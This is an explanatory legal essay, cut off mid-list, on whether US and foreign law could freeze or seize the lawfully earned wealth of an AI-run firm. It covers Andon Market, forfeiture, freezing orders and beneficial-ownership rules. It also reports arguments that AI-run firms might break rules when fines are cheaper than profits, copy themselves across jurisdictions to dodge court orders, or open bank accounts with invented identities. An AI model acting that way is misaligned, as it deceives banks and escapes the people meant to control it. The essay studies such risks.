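# Legal grounds for freezing or seizing the lawfully earned wealth of AI-run firms

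## AI-run firms and what it means to freeze or seize their money

Governments can stop people from using their own money. A court can order a bank to freeze a suspected fraudster's account, a tax agency can collect an unpaid bill from a debtor's wages, and the US Treasury can block any assets a sanctioned foreign official keeps in New York. Each of these powers comes from a law that sets a condition for its use, such as a suspected crime, a debt, or a name on a sanctions list. The legal term for such a condition is a predicate.

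An AI-run firm is a legally formed company whose business decisions an AI system makes, whoever owns the company on paper. Such a firm might earn a lot of money without breaking any law. If officials later decided the AI system was dangerous and wanted to cut off its funds, they would need a legal ground that applied to the firm, and it is not obvious that US law contains one.

Nobody has yet reported a rich AI-run firm, but the tools for building one are arriving. In September 2026 Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, released an agent called Pion, which it says can run any company without human help. Pion has access to email, phone and banking. For now it is a research preview with a waiting list, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Meow Technologies offers business bank accounts that AI agents can open and operate. By default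 the agents cannot move money on their own, according to The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents*.

### Who stands behind the AI

A company is a legal person and owns the money in its bank account. Its shareholders, or members in a limited liability company (LLC), own a stake in the company, not the cash. The AI system that runs the company owns neither. AI-run firms differ mainly in whether they have a human owner and how involved that owner is.

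In the simplest arrangement, a human owns the firm and lets an AI manage it. The owner pays for the AI, sets its limits, and can switch it off or empty the account. Officials who want to stop the spending can start by calling the owner.

An owner in name only has the same legal rights as an ordinary owner but does not use them. Such an owner might be someone who signs forms for a fee, an heir who has never looked at the accounts, or another company. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an essay about agents whose actions nobody can trace to an accountable person, describes a shell corporation that formally controls an agent but offers no real defendant and no means of paying a claim. The line between nominal and ordinary ownership is blurry, since a passive owner can become an active one by giving a single instruction.

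Finally, a firm might have no human owner. Pearson mentions creators who die or disappear, and people who set agents loose on purpose. It is harder to say whether a company can lawfully continue without a human owner than whether an agent can.

### Andon Market

The best-known AI-run business in the United States is Andon Market, a small gift shop that opened in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district on 10 April 2026. Its manager is Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the founders of Andon Labs, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to turn a profit. Luna found the painters, chose the stock, advertised the jobs and interviewed the applicants. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*,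 a post under Luna's name, states that the agent controls the bank account, purchasing and hiring, among other things, and turns to a human "Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear.

Lichtenberg (2026), reporting from a Fortune conference in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, says Petersson describes businesses of this kind as having no human decision-makers. But at the shop run by the AI Luna, humans provided the money, opened the bank account and signed the lease, and they still approve significant purchases. Petersson told NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* that Luna has full financial autonomy, but also that it has a spending cap of about $100,000. The shop's website, Andon Market, introduces Luna with the words "I own this store", but it is a marketing page.

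The firing that made Luna famous shows the same pattern. In August newspapers reported that an AI boss had fired a human for the first time, after the employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *A real-life Terminator* (The Star, 2026) calls Luna the shop's "AI proprietor", but also notes that the staff are officially employees of Andon Labs. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote, and that the lab told it to search its memory and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended parting ways, and humans reviewed and carried out the recommendation. One clerk has said it is almost as if he runs the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

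So at Andon Market, a human owner lets an AI manage the shop under close supervision. A government that wanted to stop Luna's spending would hardly need a freezing order, because Andon Labs could cancel the card. The shop also has little money to freeze. It lost $13,000 in its first weeks, and by September, according to the SFGate report that Slashdot quotes, the original $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. The shop is decent evidence that an agent can handle a company's daily business, but it is no evidence that an agent can make a company rich.

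In April, Luna, the AI running the shop, used Claude Sonnet 4.6. By December, the tablet on the counter displayed the name Claude Fable 5.2, as shown in a photograph accompanying KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*. The model making the decisions had changed, but the business had continued. This matters legally because a freeze applies to an account or a company. It would affect whichever model was in charge of the business that day, but not the same model working elsewhere.

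### Where the worry came from

Legal scholars were discussing software-controlled companies well before any software could run a shop. The law professor Shawn Bayern worked out how someone might build one under existing US law, and *Human Indignity* (Yampolskiy, 2018) reproduces the steps from a later paper by the law professor Lynn LoPucki. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member. That person then adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs how an LLC operates, which commits the company to act as an autonomous system determines. Then the member withdraws. This potentially leaves a perpetual company with no members, which needs no human to keep it going. Bayern's example was an algorithm with a Bitcoin vending machine business.

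The withdrawal is the doubtful step, because the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that many states have adopted, dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Whether the method works therefore depends a good deal on the state and the drafting. Using an owner in name only avoids this problem and takes just one signature, so that arrangement is the more realistic concern. Legislators may also make such workarounds unnecessary. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) explains a Delaware draft bill that would let AI agents serve as the legal managers of companies, and Pearson notes that Argentina's president has proposed letting them own companies outright.

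LoPucki called these companies algorithmic entities and thought them dangerous for reasons that bear on seizing their money. A government can deter an ordinary company by threatening to jail the person who controls it. If no human has control, the government can threaten little besides the company's assets. But software is easy to copy, and LoPucki observed that in some jurisdictions anyone can form a company in about an hour for as little as $70. If copies of an algorithm run companies in three jurisdictions, each company is a separate legal person, and a court order seizing the assets of one has no effect on the others. The authorities would then probably need a predicate for each company, not just one for "the AI".

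Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, added the prospect of extreme wealth. A company does not grow old or have children to support, so an AI in charge of one could reinvest everything for a very long time. Yampolskiy calculates that $1 million, invested for 150 years at the rate of return of the past century, would grow to $1.6 trillion. The formula is the ordinary one for compound interest:

final sum = starting sum × (1 + r)^t

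With t at 150 years, the result implies an annual return r of about 10%. Yampolskiy acknowledges that the $1.6 trillion figure ignores inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year, that sum would buy what roughly $19 billion buys today, even before tax. That is a large fortune but not an unprecedented one, so compounding alone would be a slow way to become a threat.

The essay also mentions quicker routes, some of which, such as click fraud and predatory pricing, can break the law. A firm that took them might give the authorities the legal grounds they need to freeze or seize its money. Using cheap automated labour is legal, as is much of what a rich company might do with the proceeds. Yampolskiy fears above all that such firms would turn wealth into political power, but the essay overstates its case here. The Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* freed companies to spend independently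 on politics but left in place the ban on corporate contributions to federal candidates. Still, independent spending has no limit, so a firm with billions could lawfully do an enormous amount of it.

### Freezing, seizing and taking

In law, "freeze" and "seize" are different acts with different conditions, though the words are close to synonyms in everyday speech. A statute that allows one may well not allow the other.

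| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The fact that a statute requires before the authorities may use a power | Proof of a drug sale, before a court may take the dealer's profits |
| Freeze (or block) | A ban on dealings in property, while ownership stays where it was | A bank refuses to let a sanctioned businessman withdraw his own deposit |
| Seizure | Taking physical or legal custody of property, for a time or pending a decision on ownership | Agents with a warrant carry off a suspected smuggler's cash |
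| Forfeiture | Permanent loss of ownership to the state because of a link between the property and an offence | A court gives the government title to cash that came from smuggling |
| Vesting | Transfer of title in frozen property to the government under emergency or wartime law | During the Second World War the US government took title to German-owned shares in American companies |
| Designation | The official act that names a person or entity as a sanctions target | The Treasury adds a shipping company to its sanctions list |

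People who talk of cutting off an AI's funds usually mean a freeze. A freeze is quick, and it works without transferring ownership of the money, because a firm that cannot pay its cloud provider will soon have trouble running its AI. Forfeiture is slower and more drastic, and it depends on where the money came from. Property is tainted if it came from an offence or if someone used it in one, and untainted otherwise.

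In sanctions law, by contrast, the central condition is often a foreign interest, meaning a foreign country's or foreign national's stake in the property. A law could also use what may be called a status-based trigger, a condition that depends on what an entity is or what risk it poses, whether or not it has done anything wrong. For example, a rule could let regulators freeze the assets of any company controlled by an unlicensed AI system.

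### The example firm and the argument

We can test each power on a single hypothetical company. Suppose that an AI agent runs a US company and has earned it $400 million by selling things that customers wanted at prices they agreed to. The company has paid its taxes and its suppliers, and it keeps its money in ordinary US banks. Its only owner, a US citizen, collects no dividends and gives no instructions. Nobody accuses the company of an offence.

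The company is hypothetical and very different from a shop that sells too many candles. According to Lichtenberg, Petersson guessed at the Fortune conference in June 2026 that AI might be about two years from running something like Walmart, but he is in the business of selling such systems. The example is useful because its facts are easy to change one at a time. If the company has a foreign shareholder, an unpaid tax bill, or fraud in its sales records, a different set of powers may apply.

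With the facts as they stand, there is a simple argument that the money is out of reach:

1. The state may freeze or take property only when the facts satisfy a legal predicate.
2. Existing predicates require a wrong, a debt, a foreign link or a special status.
3. A lawful AI-run firm can lack all of these.
4. So the authorities could not freeze its money without new law.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. The safest premise is that the government needs a legal predicate to freeze or seize a firm's money. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to deprive anyone, including a company, of property without due process of law, and officials who freeze an account generally have to point to a law that lets them.

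The list of existing predicates is much easier to disprove because it is a claim about every statute in force. A single overlooked power would disprove it, if that power applied to a company like the example firm.

The premise is only that a lawful firm can lack all of these things. It could be true but matter little in practice if companies with $400 million nearly always turn out to have broken some rule. Yampolskiy remarks that most people have broken some law, and worries that an AI could use this against humans. Investigators could presumably use a company's past violations against it in the same way.

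The meaning of "new law" is also open to argument. A president might read an old statute more broadly than anyone has before, most obviously the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main US sanctions statute, which requires a foreign interest. The conclusion also does not cover voluntary action. A bank may close an account on its own initiative, although it normally has to return the money, and the passive owner may agree to switch the agent off.

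This matters because discussions of how to control AI rely heavily on the power to cut off funds. Pearson points out that what agents need most, such as computing power, hardware and energy, comes from human sellers who want human money, so cutting off that money looks like a strong means of control. The essay deals briefly with whether the law could reach an agent's money in the regular banking system, saying "there's no issue" because normal remedies will be available.

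For an agent that has already done damage, this is probably right, since there is a victim with a claim or a prosecutor with a charge. But officials might conclude that an AI system was dangerous before it had harmed anyone, based on the results of safety tests or the amount of computing power its company had started to buy. Cutting off the money would do the most good at that stage, when there are the fewest grounds for using the ordinary remedies.

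A power to freeze a firm's money before finding any wrongdoing, if broad enough to cover the example firm, might also cover a great many companies that had done nothing more than worry an official. The first person harmed would be the passive owner, who would lose the use of a $400 million company without having done anything wrong.

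## Why forfeiture and freezing laws depend on a wrong

Apart from taxes and fines, forfeiture is the main way American governments take private money without paying for it, so it makes sense to test it first on the example firm. It has always depended on some kind of wrongdoing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* (2015), the crimes that traditionally led to forfeiture either threatened the government's revenue, as smuggling did, or resembled public nuisances, as gambling did. Racketeering laws later extended forfeiture to highly profitable crimes, even those that cost the treasury nothing. Rich businesses could then face forfeiture, but only if they got rich through crime.

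Lawmakers also have a constitutional reason to keep the link to wrongdoing. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court has allowed forfeiture without payment, as in *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), but a law that took lawfully earned money would be much harder to distinguish from an ordinary taking.

### Civil forfeiture

Civil forfeiture is a lawsuit against property, which is why cases have names like *United States v. $448,342.85*. The government does not have to convict or even charge anyone, but it does need an offence. *Civil Seizure and Forfeiture*, part of the staff manual of the IRS, the US tax agency, explains that these laws treat the property itself as the wrongdoer. The government can therefore take only property that someone used to commit an offence, or that came from or is traceable to one.

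The main list of offences is in section 981 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It covers bank fraud, computer fraud, counterfeiting and many other crimes by number, as well as everything that the money-laundering statute classes as "specified unlawful activity", which includes mail and wire fraud. Every item on the list is a violation of some law, and the list does not include being rich, dangerous or run by software.

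The government must then connect the property to the offence. For most of the listed crimes it can take only the proceeds, which the statute calculates differently depending on the case. If the business was entirely illegal, the proceeds are everything it took in. If it sold lawful goods in an illegal manner, the owner may subtract the direct cost of supplying them, but not overheads or income tax. When the government argues that someone used the property to commit a crime, it must show a "substantial connection" between the property and the crime.

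One provision applies regardless of where the money came from. Section 981 makes forfeitable "all assets, foreign or domestic" of any entity engaged in planning or carrying out a federal crime of terrorism. If the example firm's AI were planning a terrorist attack, the government could seek forfeiture of the whole $400 million, including honest profit. This is the closest that ordinary US forfeiture law comes to confiscating a company's wealth because the company is dangerous. But the danger has to consist of a particular kind of crime, and a worrying result on a safety test falls far short of that.

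To seize the money, agents normally need a warrant, which, like a search warrant, requires showing a judge probable cause. Under section 983 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the government then generally has 60 days to notify people with an interest in the property. If someone files a claim, it has another 90 days to go to court or return the property. The same section requires the government to prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that the property is forfeitable. If the government wins, the law treats it as having owned the property since the offence, so giving the money away after that does not put it out of reach.

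Section 983 protects innocent owners, but it would do little for the example firm's passive shareholder. An "owner", for this purpose, must have an interest in the specific property, and a shareholder has none in the company's cash. The definition also excludes "a nominee who exercises no dominion or control over the property", which fairly describes someone who signs forms for a fee. So if an AI-run firm did commit a crime, its human owner would probably struggle to save the money. But the owner needs a defence only if the government has a case, and it has no case against the example firm.

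The company itself would have somewhat better protection. A court can release seized property if keeping it would stop a business from functioning. This rule usually excludes money, but it covers money that is part of a legitimate business's assets. A court must also reduce any forfeiture that is grossly disproportionate to the offence. None of these safeguards applies to forfeiture under IEEPA, the sanctions statute, because section 983 expressly excludes it.

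### Criminal forfeiture and substitute assets

Criminal forfeiture is part of a convicted defendant's sentence, so the government must first prove the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. Section 982 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code lists many of the same offences as the civil forfeiture statute. If it omits an offence, another statute usually lets prosecutors seek criminal forfeiture where civil forfeiture would be available. The government used that statute in *United States v. Nicolo* to pursue the proceeds of mail and wire fraud.

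After a conviction, the government can also take money that has nothing to do with the crime. Section 853 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code supplies the procedure for most criminal forfeitures. If a defendant has spent the stolen money, sent it abroad or mixed it with other funds so that it can't easily be separated, the section requires the court to order the defendant to give up other property "up to the value" of what is missing. This other property, which lawyers call substitute assets, may have been earned lawfully.

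Substitute assets are the strongest counterexample in US law to the idea that lawfully earned money is safe from forfeiture. But the amount a court can take depends on the size of the crime rather than the defendant's wealth. Most federal appeals courts also read section 853 as allowing only tainted property to be frozen before trial, so a defendant can usually go on spending lawfully earned money until the verdict. This makes substitute assets of little use to officials who want to cut off an AI system's funds quickly.

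Section 853 also contains a presumption about unexplained wealth, which applies only after a conviction for a drug felony. If the convicted person acquired property around the time of the felony and had no other likely source for it, the court presumes that it came from drugs. Section 982 borrows the rest of the procedure for fraud and money laundering but leaves out this presumption.

### If $3 million of the $400 million came from fraud

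The example firm is innocent by definition. Suppose instead that its AI made false claims about a product and sold $3 million worth of it to people who would not otherwise have bought it, and that the courts hold the firm responsible. The customers' payments went into an account that now holds $60 million, and the firm's other $340 million is in other banks. The table shows the most that the government could expect to take through forfeiture, depending on what it can prove.

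| What the government proves | Maximum forfeiture |
|---|---|
| Fraud, with the $3 million still traceable | $3 million |
| The same, where the product was lawful and cost $1 million to supply | $2 million |
| Fraud more than a year ago, in a civil case, where the account once fell to $1 million before filling up again | $1 million |
| A fraud conviction, where the $3 million has gone | $3 million of clean money, as substitute assets |
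| A money-laundering conviction, where the firm used the $60 million account to hide the fraud | $60 million |
| A money-laundering conviction, where the firm swept all its money through one account to hide the fraud | $400 million, unless a court finds that excessive |

The third row needs explaining. Money is fungible, meaning one dollar is as good as another, so no particular dollars in a mixed bank account are the tainted ones. For the first year, civil forfeiture law lets the government take identical money from the same account without tracing it. After that, the government has to trace. A common method, the lowest intermediate balance rule, treats the tainted money as still in the account as long as the balance never falls below the tainted amount. If the balance drops to $1 million, at most $1 million of the tainted money can be left, and later deposits do not restore what left the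 account. One judge called this rule a "legal fiction", which seems fair, but tracing mixed money requires some fiction.

That case was *United States v. Rothstein (In Re Rothstein, Rosenfeldt, Adler, P.A.)* (2013), decided by the Eleventh Circuit, a regional federal appeals court. Scott Rothstein, a Florida lawyer, ran a Ponzi scheme through the accounts of his seventy-attorney firm, which also had real clients and took in $12 million from them in the first ten months of 2009. The court held that after four years of mixing, the scheme's money and the firm's legitimate income were too hard to separate for the government to forfeit the accounts as proceeds. The government could instead pursue Rothstein's own interest in the firm as a substitute asset, up to the value of the missing proceeds.

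The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a single transfer of $3 million had gone into an account holding $160,000, which the authorities froze almost at once. The fraud money in that case was easy to trace, so the government could take it directly. An AI-run firm with thousands of sales a day would be much more like Rothstein's law firm. It would still lose $3 million, since the government could take the firm's clean money as a substitute, but it would keep the other $397 million.

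Forfeiture for money laundering can exceed the proceeds of the offence because the statute covers all property "involved in" it. In the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Tencer* (1997), Louisiana chiropractor Steven Tencer had billed insurers for treatment that patients never received. The evidence tied about $452,000 to the fraud, but Tencer also had legitimate income, and he kept money in banks around the country. Shortly after federal agents searched the clinic, he moved it all into a new Las Vegas account within a few days and arranged for a security company to deliver about $1,055,000 in cash to an airport, but agents got to the account first. The trial judge reduced the forfeiture to $700,000. The appeals court ordered Tencer to forfeit the entire balance, reasoning that the legitimate money had helped to hide the proceeds of the fraud.

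The same court required the government to show that Tencer pooled the funds to disguise where they came from. Keeping clean and dirty money together was not enough by itself. One laundering transaction also does not make everything the defendant owns forfeitable. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Bornfield* (1998), an accountant had taken roughly $13,000 in drug money and written a cheque for about the same amount from his personal account. The forfeiture order apparently named his business account. The appeals court threw the order out because the business account had no connection with the laundering, but it accepted that the government might have taken all the money in the personal account if that money had helped to hide the crime. So the number of accounts a firm keeps, and how it moves money among them, could matter more than the size of the fraud.

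A related offence, in section 1957 of Title 18, prohibits knowingly making transactions of more than $10,000 with the proceeds of certain crimes, even if nobody tries to hide anything. *Untangling Laundered Funds* (Spensley, 2023) describes the difficulty of applying this rule to an account that mixes clean and criminal money. Suppose the example firm pays a $5 million cloud-computing bill from its $60 million account, of which 5% is fraud money. If every payment is treated as containing the same 5% share, this one includes $250,000 of fraud money and can be money laundering. If clean money is treated as leaving first, the payment contains no fraud money and could be an ordinary expense.

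A laundering charge also widens what the government can freeze before trial. Since all property involved in the laundering is forfeitable, a court may freeze the full $60 million account after an indictment. Before an indictment, it may freeze the account for up to 14 days without telling the firm if prosecutors show probable cause and a risk that the money will disappear. Two weeks without cash might be enough to stop a firm that pays by the hour for the AI that runs it.

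The Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines is the main obstacle to prosecutors using a $3 million fraud to take $400 million. Tencer lost a little over twice what the evidence tied to the fraud, which the Fifth Circuit thought acceptable after three years of crime. A forfeiture of $400 million would be 133 times the fraud. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare on leaving the country, partly because the money was lawfully his and he was taking it to pay a lawful debt. An archived Department of Justice policy, *Asset Forfeiture Approval, Consultation, and Notification Requirements*, also required prosecutors to consult headquarters before seeking to forfeit a business on the theory that it had facilitated laundering.

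The $60 million account is a more realistic target, and even that is twenty times the fraud. A laundering charge is therefore prosecutors' best tool for turning a small crime into a large loss. Whether an AI-run firm is likely to have committed some small crime is a separate question, but none of the forfeitures in the table is possible without one.

### Freezing money before a judgment

English courts can grant a freezing injunction to stop a company that is being sued for damages from spending or hiding its money before judgment, if the claimant has a good arguable case and there is a real risk that the company will do so. American federal courts mostly lack this power in damages cases. In *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo, S. A. v. Alliance Bond Fund, Inc.* (1999), investment funds had bought unsecured notes from a Mexican holding company that later ran into financial trouble and missed an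 interest payment. The funds sued for the debt and asked the court to stop the company from disposing of its assets in the meantime. The Supreme Court held that federal judges had no power to do this, because the English courts whose powers they inherited in 1789 would not have helped a creditor who had not yet won a judgment.

The ruling protects debtors only in some cases. *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo, S.A. v. Alliance Bond Fund, Inc* (1999), a memo that the law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett issued three weeks later, describes the ruling as covering private creditors who want money judgments, at least where the assets lie outside the court's territory. Claimants who say that particular property is rightfully theirs can still ask for a freeze, and state laws let some creditors attach a debtor's property before judgment, usually on evidence of fraud or of an attempt to hide the property.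 All of these people have a grievance against the debtor, but nobody has one against the example firm. Even a neighbour with a strong claim for damages would normally have to win the case before reaching the firm's money.

Congress has given the government more power than private creditors have. Section 1345 of Title 18, reprinted in the Supreme Court's *Luis v. United States*, lets the Attorney General sue to stop anyone who is "violating or about to violate" the federal fraud laws. For banking and health care offences, a court may freeze the money that came from the crime and, if that money is gone, other property "of equivalent value". The equivalent-value provision applied to Sila Luis, whom prosecutors charged with Medicare fraud. The ABA Journal's *Law allowing pretrial freeze on assets untainted by crime violates Sixth Amendment* reports that the government obtained an order freezing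 $2 million of her assets, and that the Supreme Court ruled for her in 2016, five to three.

*Luis* barred the government from freezing untainted money that the defendant needed to hire a lawyer, because the freeze violated her Sixth Amendment right to counsel. It did not bar freezing untainted money in general. Four justices balanced the right to counsel against the government's interest in keeping money for victims and penalties. Justice Clarence Thomas supplied the fifth vote on a different ground, the firm historical line between tainted and untainted assets. Howe (2016), in *Pretrial freeze of untainted assets violates the Sixth Amendment right to counsel*, doubted that the decision would have much effect, because the government can still freeze tainted assets and use tracing rules to identify them in mixed accounts. A company relying on *Luis* could probably protect a reasonable legal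 budget, but it could not protect $400 million.

*Luis* therefore suggests that clean money can sometimes be frozen. Section 1345 lets the government freeze it without convicting anyone, but only where a banking or health care offence has already produced proceeds. The words "about to violate" let the government go to court earlier to seek an order against the violation itself. Evidence that an AI system was preparing to deceive a bank might justify an order forbidding the deception, but not a freeze on equivalent property, because the crime would not yet have produced anything. Evidence that the system was powerful and hard to predict would justify neither. A freeze on equivalent property is also limited to the value of the crime's proceeds, regardless of the firm's size.

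Regulators' freezes also depend on evidence of a wrong. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, can ask a court to freeze a company's assets while it sues, to preserve money for investors who may be owed it. It must produce evidence that someone has broken the securities laws or is about to. The Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer fraud, can seek injunctions on similar grounds, but since the Supreme Court decided *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), it has had to use other statutes to recover money.

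The SEC can act even earlier. If it is investigating possible violations by a publicly traded company, and the company seems likely to make extraordinary payments to its executives or other insiders, the SEC can ask a court to hold those payments in escrow for 45 days. The investigation must be lawful, but the SEC does not have to show that anyone broke the law. Even this power would not apply to the example firm, which has no publicly traded shares and pays its owner nothing.

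### The broadest confiscation laws abroad

Several other countries have tried to make confiscation easier by not requiring the state to prove a particular crime. If any law allows a government to take honestly earned money because of who holds it, that law is probably among these statutes.

| Law | What the state must show | Is proof of lawful earning a full defence? |
|---|---|---|
| British unexplained wealth order | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the holder's lawful income could not have paid for the property, or that it came from unlawful conduct. The holder must also be a foreign political figure or have suspected links to serious crime | Yes |
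| British account freezing order | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the money came from unlawful conduct, or that someone intends to use it for such conduct | No, because an unlawful intended use is enough |
| Australian federal unexplained wealth order | Reasonable grounds to suspect that a person's total wealth exceeds what the person lawfully acquired. The person must then show that it did not come from offences within the law's reach | Yes |
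| Western Australian unexplained wealth declaration | That a person's wealth probably exceeds what the person lawfully acquired, with a presumption in the state's favour | Yes |
| Article 16 of EU Directive 2024/1260 | That property found during a criminal investigation came from the activities of a criminal organisation | Yes |
| Italian preventive confiscation | Factual grounds for placing a person in a listed category, such as suspected mafia members or people who live off crime, and assets out of proportion to the person's income or derived from crime | Yes |

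A British unexplained wealth order requires the holder of property worth more than £50,000 to explain how they paid for it. The order does not take the property, but a court can freeze it while the holder answers. If the holder ignores the order, the property is presumed to have come from crime, which makes a later confiscation case much easier to win. In *National Crime Agency v Baker* (2020), the High Court cancelled orders over London homes worth about £80 million, after finding that complicated offshore ownership was not in itself a reason for suspicion. By the same reasoning, an AI running a company while its owner stays away should not be suspicious in itself.

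Account freezing orders are quicker and cheaper. British investigators can get one from a magistrates' court on reasonable suspicion, for any account with at least £1,000 in it, and it can last for up to two years. These orders are also the clearest example in the table of a power that can reach clean money, because an intention to use the balance for unlawful conduct is enough. A British court could freeze the example firm's honest profits if police suspected that the AI meant to spend them on stolen passwords, but not if it meant to spend them on more computing power, which is legal.

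Western Australia has gone further than Britain. Its prosecutors can apply for an unexplained wealth declaration without suspecting the person of any crime at all. The court compares two sums:

unexplained wealth = total wealth − lawfully acquired wealth

The person owes the state whatever is left over. The law presumes that everything the person has was acquired unlawfully unless the person proves otherwise. With good records, the example firm would owe nothing, because the calculation is $400 million minus $400 million. If it could document only $350 million of its sales, it could owe $50 million even though it had earned all of its money honestly. This reversed burden of proof is dangerous to honest people with poor records, but it should not trouble a company whose software logs every sale, provided that the court trusts the log.

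Australia's federal law works on the same principle but is tied more closely to crime. Once a court finds reasonable grounds for suspicion, the person has to satisfy it that the wealth did not come from certain offences, mainly federal and foreign offences and state offences with a federal connection. A company that had broken no law would lose nothing under either law except the cost of proving its case.

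The European Union's directive is much more cautious. Under Article 16, "Confiscation of unexplained wealth linked to criminal conduct", a court may consider that a person's property is far out of proportion to their lawful income and has no plausible lawful source, but it must still be satisfied that the property came from crimes committed within a criminal organisation. EU governments had until 23 November 2026 to pass their own laws implementing the directive. Governments often miss such deadlines, so anyone asking whether the power is available yet has to check country by country. This hardly matters for the example firm, because a national law that followed the directive faithfully would require organised crime.

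Italian courts can confiscate property from people they find "socially dangerous" without convicting them of a crime. However, they infer the danger from evidence of past crime, such as signs that a person works with the mafia or lives on the proceeds of theft, and not from the harm someone might do in future by lawful means. They may then take assets that the person cannot account for, generally those acquired during the period in which the court finds the person was dangerous. In *De Tommaso v. Italy* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights criticised the law as too vague about whom it covered. Italy's Constitutional Court narrowed it in 2019 by striking out the loosest category, people who habitually engaged in "unlawful dealings".

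Italian courts have another power that would suit an AI-run firm better than confiscation. If a business has made it easier for other people to commit crimes, a court can put it under judicial administration, in which a court-appointed manager oversees or runs the business for a limited time. A Milan court did this to Uber's Italian arm in 2020 over the exploitation of delivery riders, and to a company in the Dior fashion group in 2024 over conditions at its subcontractors. These were large firms with lawful revenues, which the court let them keep. Replacing the manager is also closer to what a worried government would want, because the trouble with an AI-run firm is who runs it rather than its money. But a court can still use this power only if the business has helped someone who is committing a crime.

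Of all these laws, Western Australia's comes closest to applying without an offence, because the state does not have to allege one. But it would be almost useless against the example firm, which could defeat it by using its accounts to show that it earned its wealth lawfully. Such proof does not help under some other laws. In Australia's Northern Territory, a person with three drug convictions in ten years can lose all their property, however they acquired it. In *Attorney-General (NT) v Emmerson* (2014), the High Court upheld the forfeiture of more than A$850,000 in property, nearly all of it lawfully acquired. That law still requires convictions, just as the American terrorism provision requires a terrorist plot.

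Laws that apply regardless of where money came from require a crime, actual or intended. Unexplained wealth laws do not require one, but a company can fully answer them by showing that its money came from an honest source. This is probably no coincidence, because legislators wrote unexplained wealth laws to catch criminals whose crimes prosecutors could not prove. The unexplained money serves as indirect evidence of a crime, and it stops being evidence once the company has explained it.

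## Whether a lawful AI-run firm would be free of violations

The third step of the argument is that a lawful AI-run firm can lack every predicate. The example firm lacks them only because we defined it that way, and a sceptic could reply that no real company fits the definition. A business with $400 million has opened bank accounts, filed tax returns and sold goods under rules that vary from state to state, and it has almost certainly got something wrong. Putting an AI in charge could make mistakes more likely, because nobody checks most of its decisions and many official forms are designed for companies run by humans. Once investigators find a mistake, they have a predicate and don't need to show that the AI is dangerous.

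Some people also expect AI-run firms to break rules on purpose. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, describes a paper by Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. They argue that such a firm can break a rule whenever the sums favour it:

expected profit > chance of detection × fine

If an illegal shortcut earned $500,000 and carried a 10% chance of a $2 million fine, the expected fine would be $200,000, so the shortcut would be profitable on average. Human managers face the same calculation but also have to consider prison. The prediction that AI-run firms would take such shortcuts is based on incentives, and there seem to be no figures on how often these firms break the law. It also assumes that the AI pursues only profit, which depends on how its developer trained it.

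In any case, the sceptic's argument requires a violation that gives the authorities a claim on a large part of the money.

### False statements to a bank

American banks must identify the humans who own or control a company when it first opens an account. The federal rule, eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, defines these "beneficial owners" as everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" it. Whoever opens the account certifies this information to the best of their knowledge.

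The example firm can easily answer the ownership question, because one human owns all of it, but the control question is harder. FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs*, guidance from the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering, describes the person to name as a high-level official who is responsible for how the organisation runs and has access to information about its daily operations. It also rules out "nominees" and "straw men". The firm's owner gives no instructions, and the AI is not an individual, so the firm may have no truthful answer to the control question.

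A false answer to a federally insured bank could be a crime, because section 1014 of Title 18 forbids knowingly making a false statement to influence such a bank. Even a trivial falsehood can count, because the Supreme Court declined in 1997 to read a materiality requirement into the statute, as Cadwalader's *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements from False Statement Liability* explains. But the statute does not cover statements that are misleading without being false, according to the unanimous ruling recorded in SCOTUSblog's *Thompson v. United States* (2025).

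Whether the answer is false therefore depends on the wording of the form. Listing the owner as managing member is truthful if the owner holds that title, even though it suggests someone more active, but a statement that the owner runs the business from day to day is false. Prosecutors might still charge a true but misleading answer as bank fraud, but they would have to prove a scheme to deceive the bank.

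Some AI-run firms will never face the question. A February 2026 FinCEN order lets a bank limit its checks to a company's first account there, unless the bank learns something that casts doubt on the earlier answers or its own risk procedures call for another check. If a founder personally ran the company when it opened the account and handed it over to an AI a year later, the founder's answers were true when given.

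The risk is much greater if the AI set up the company itself. *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), an ACAMS Today article by Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, suggests that an AI agent could open an account remotely with an invented name and a generated passport image. The name would be false no matter how carefully the form was worded.

### Who the beneficial owner is

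Knobel had asked a few months earlier who the beneficial owner is when an AI runs a company. The international definition is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner* (2025) considers four cases:

- A human controls the company and uses AI to invent a false identity for the paperwork.
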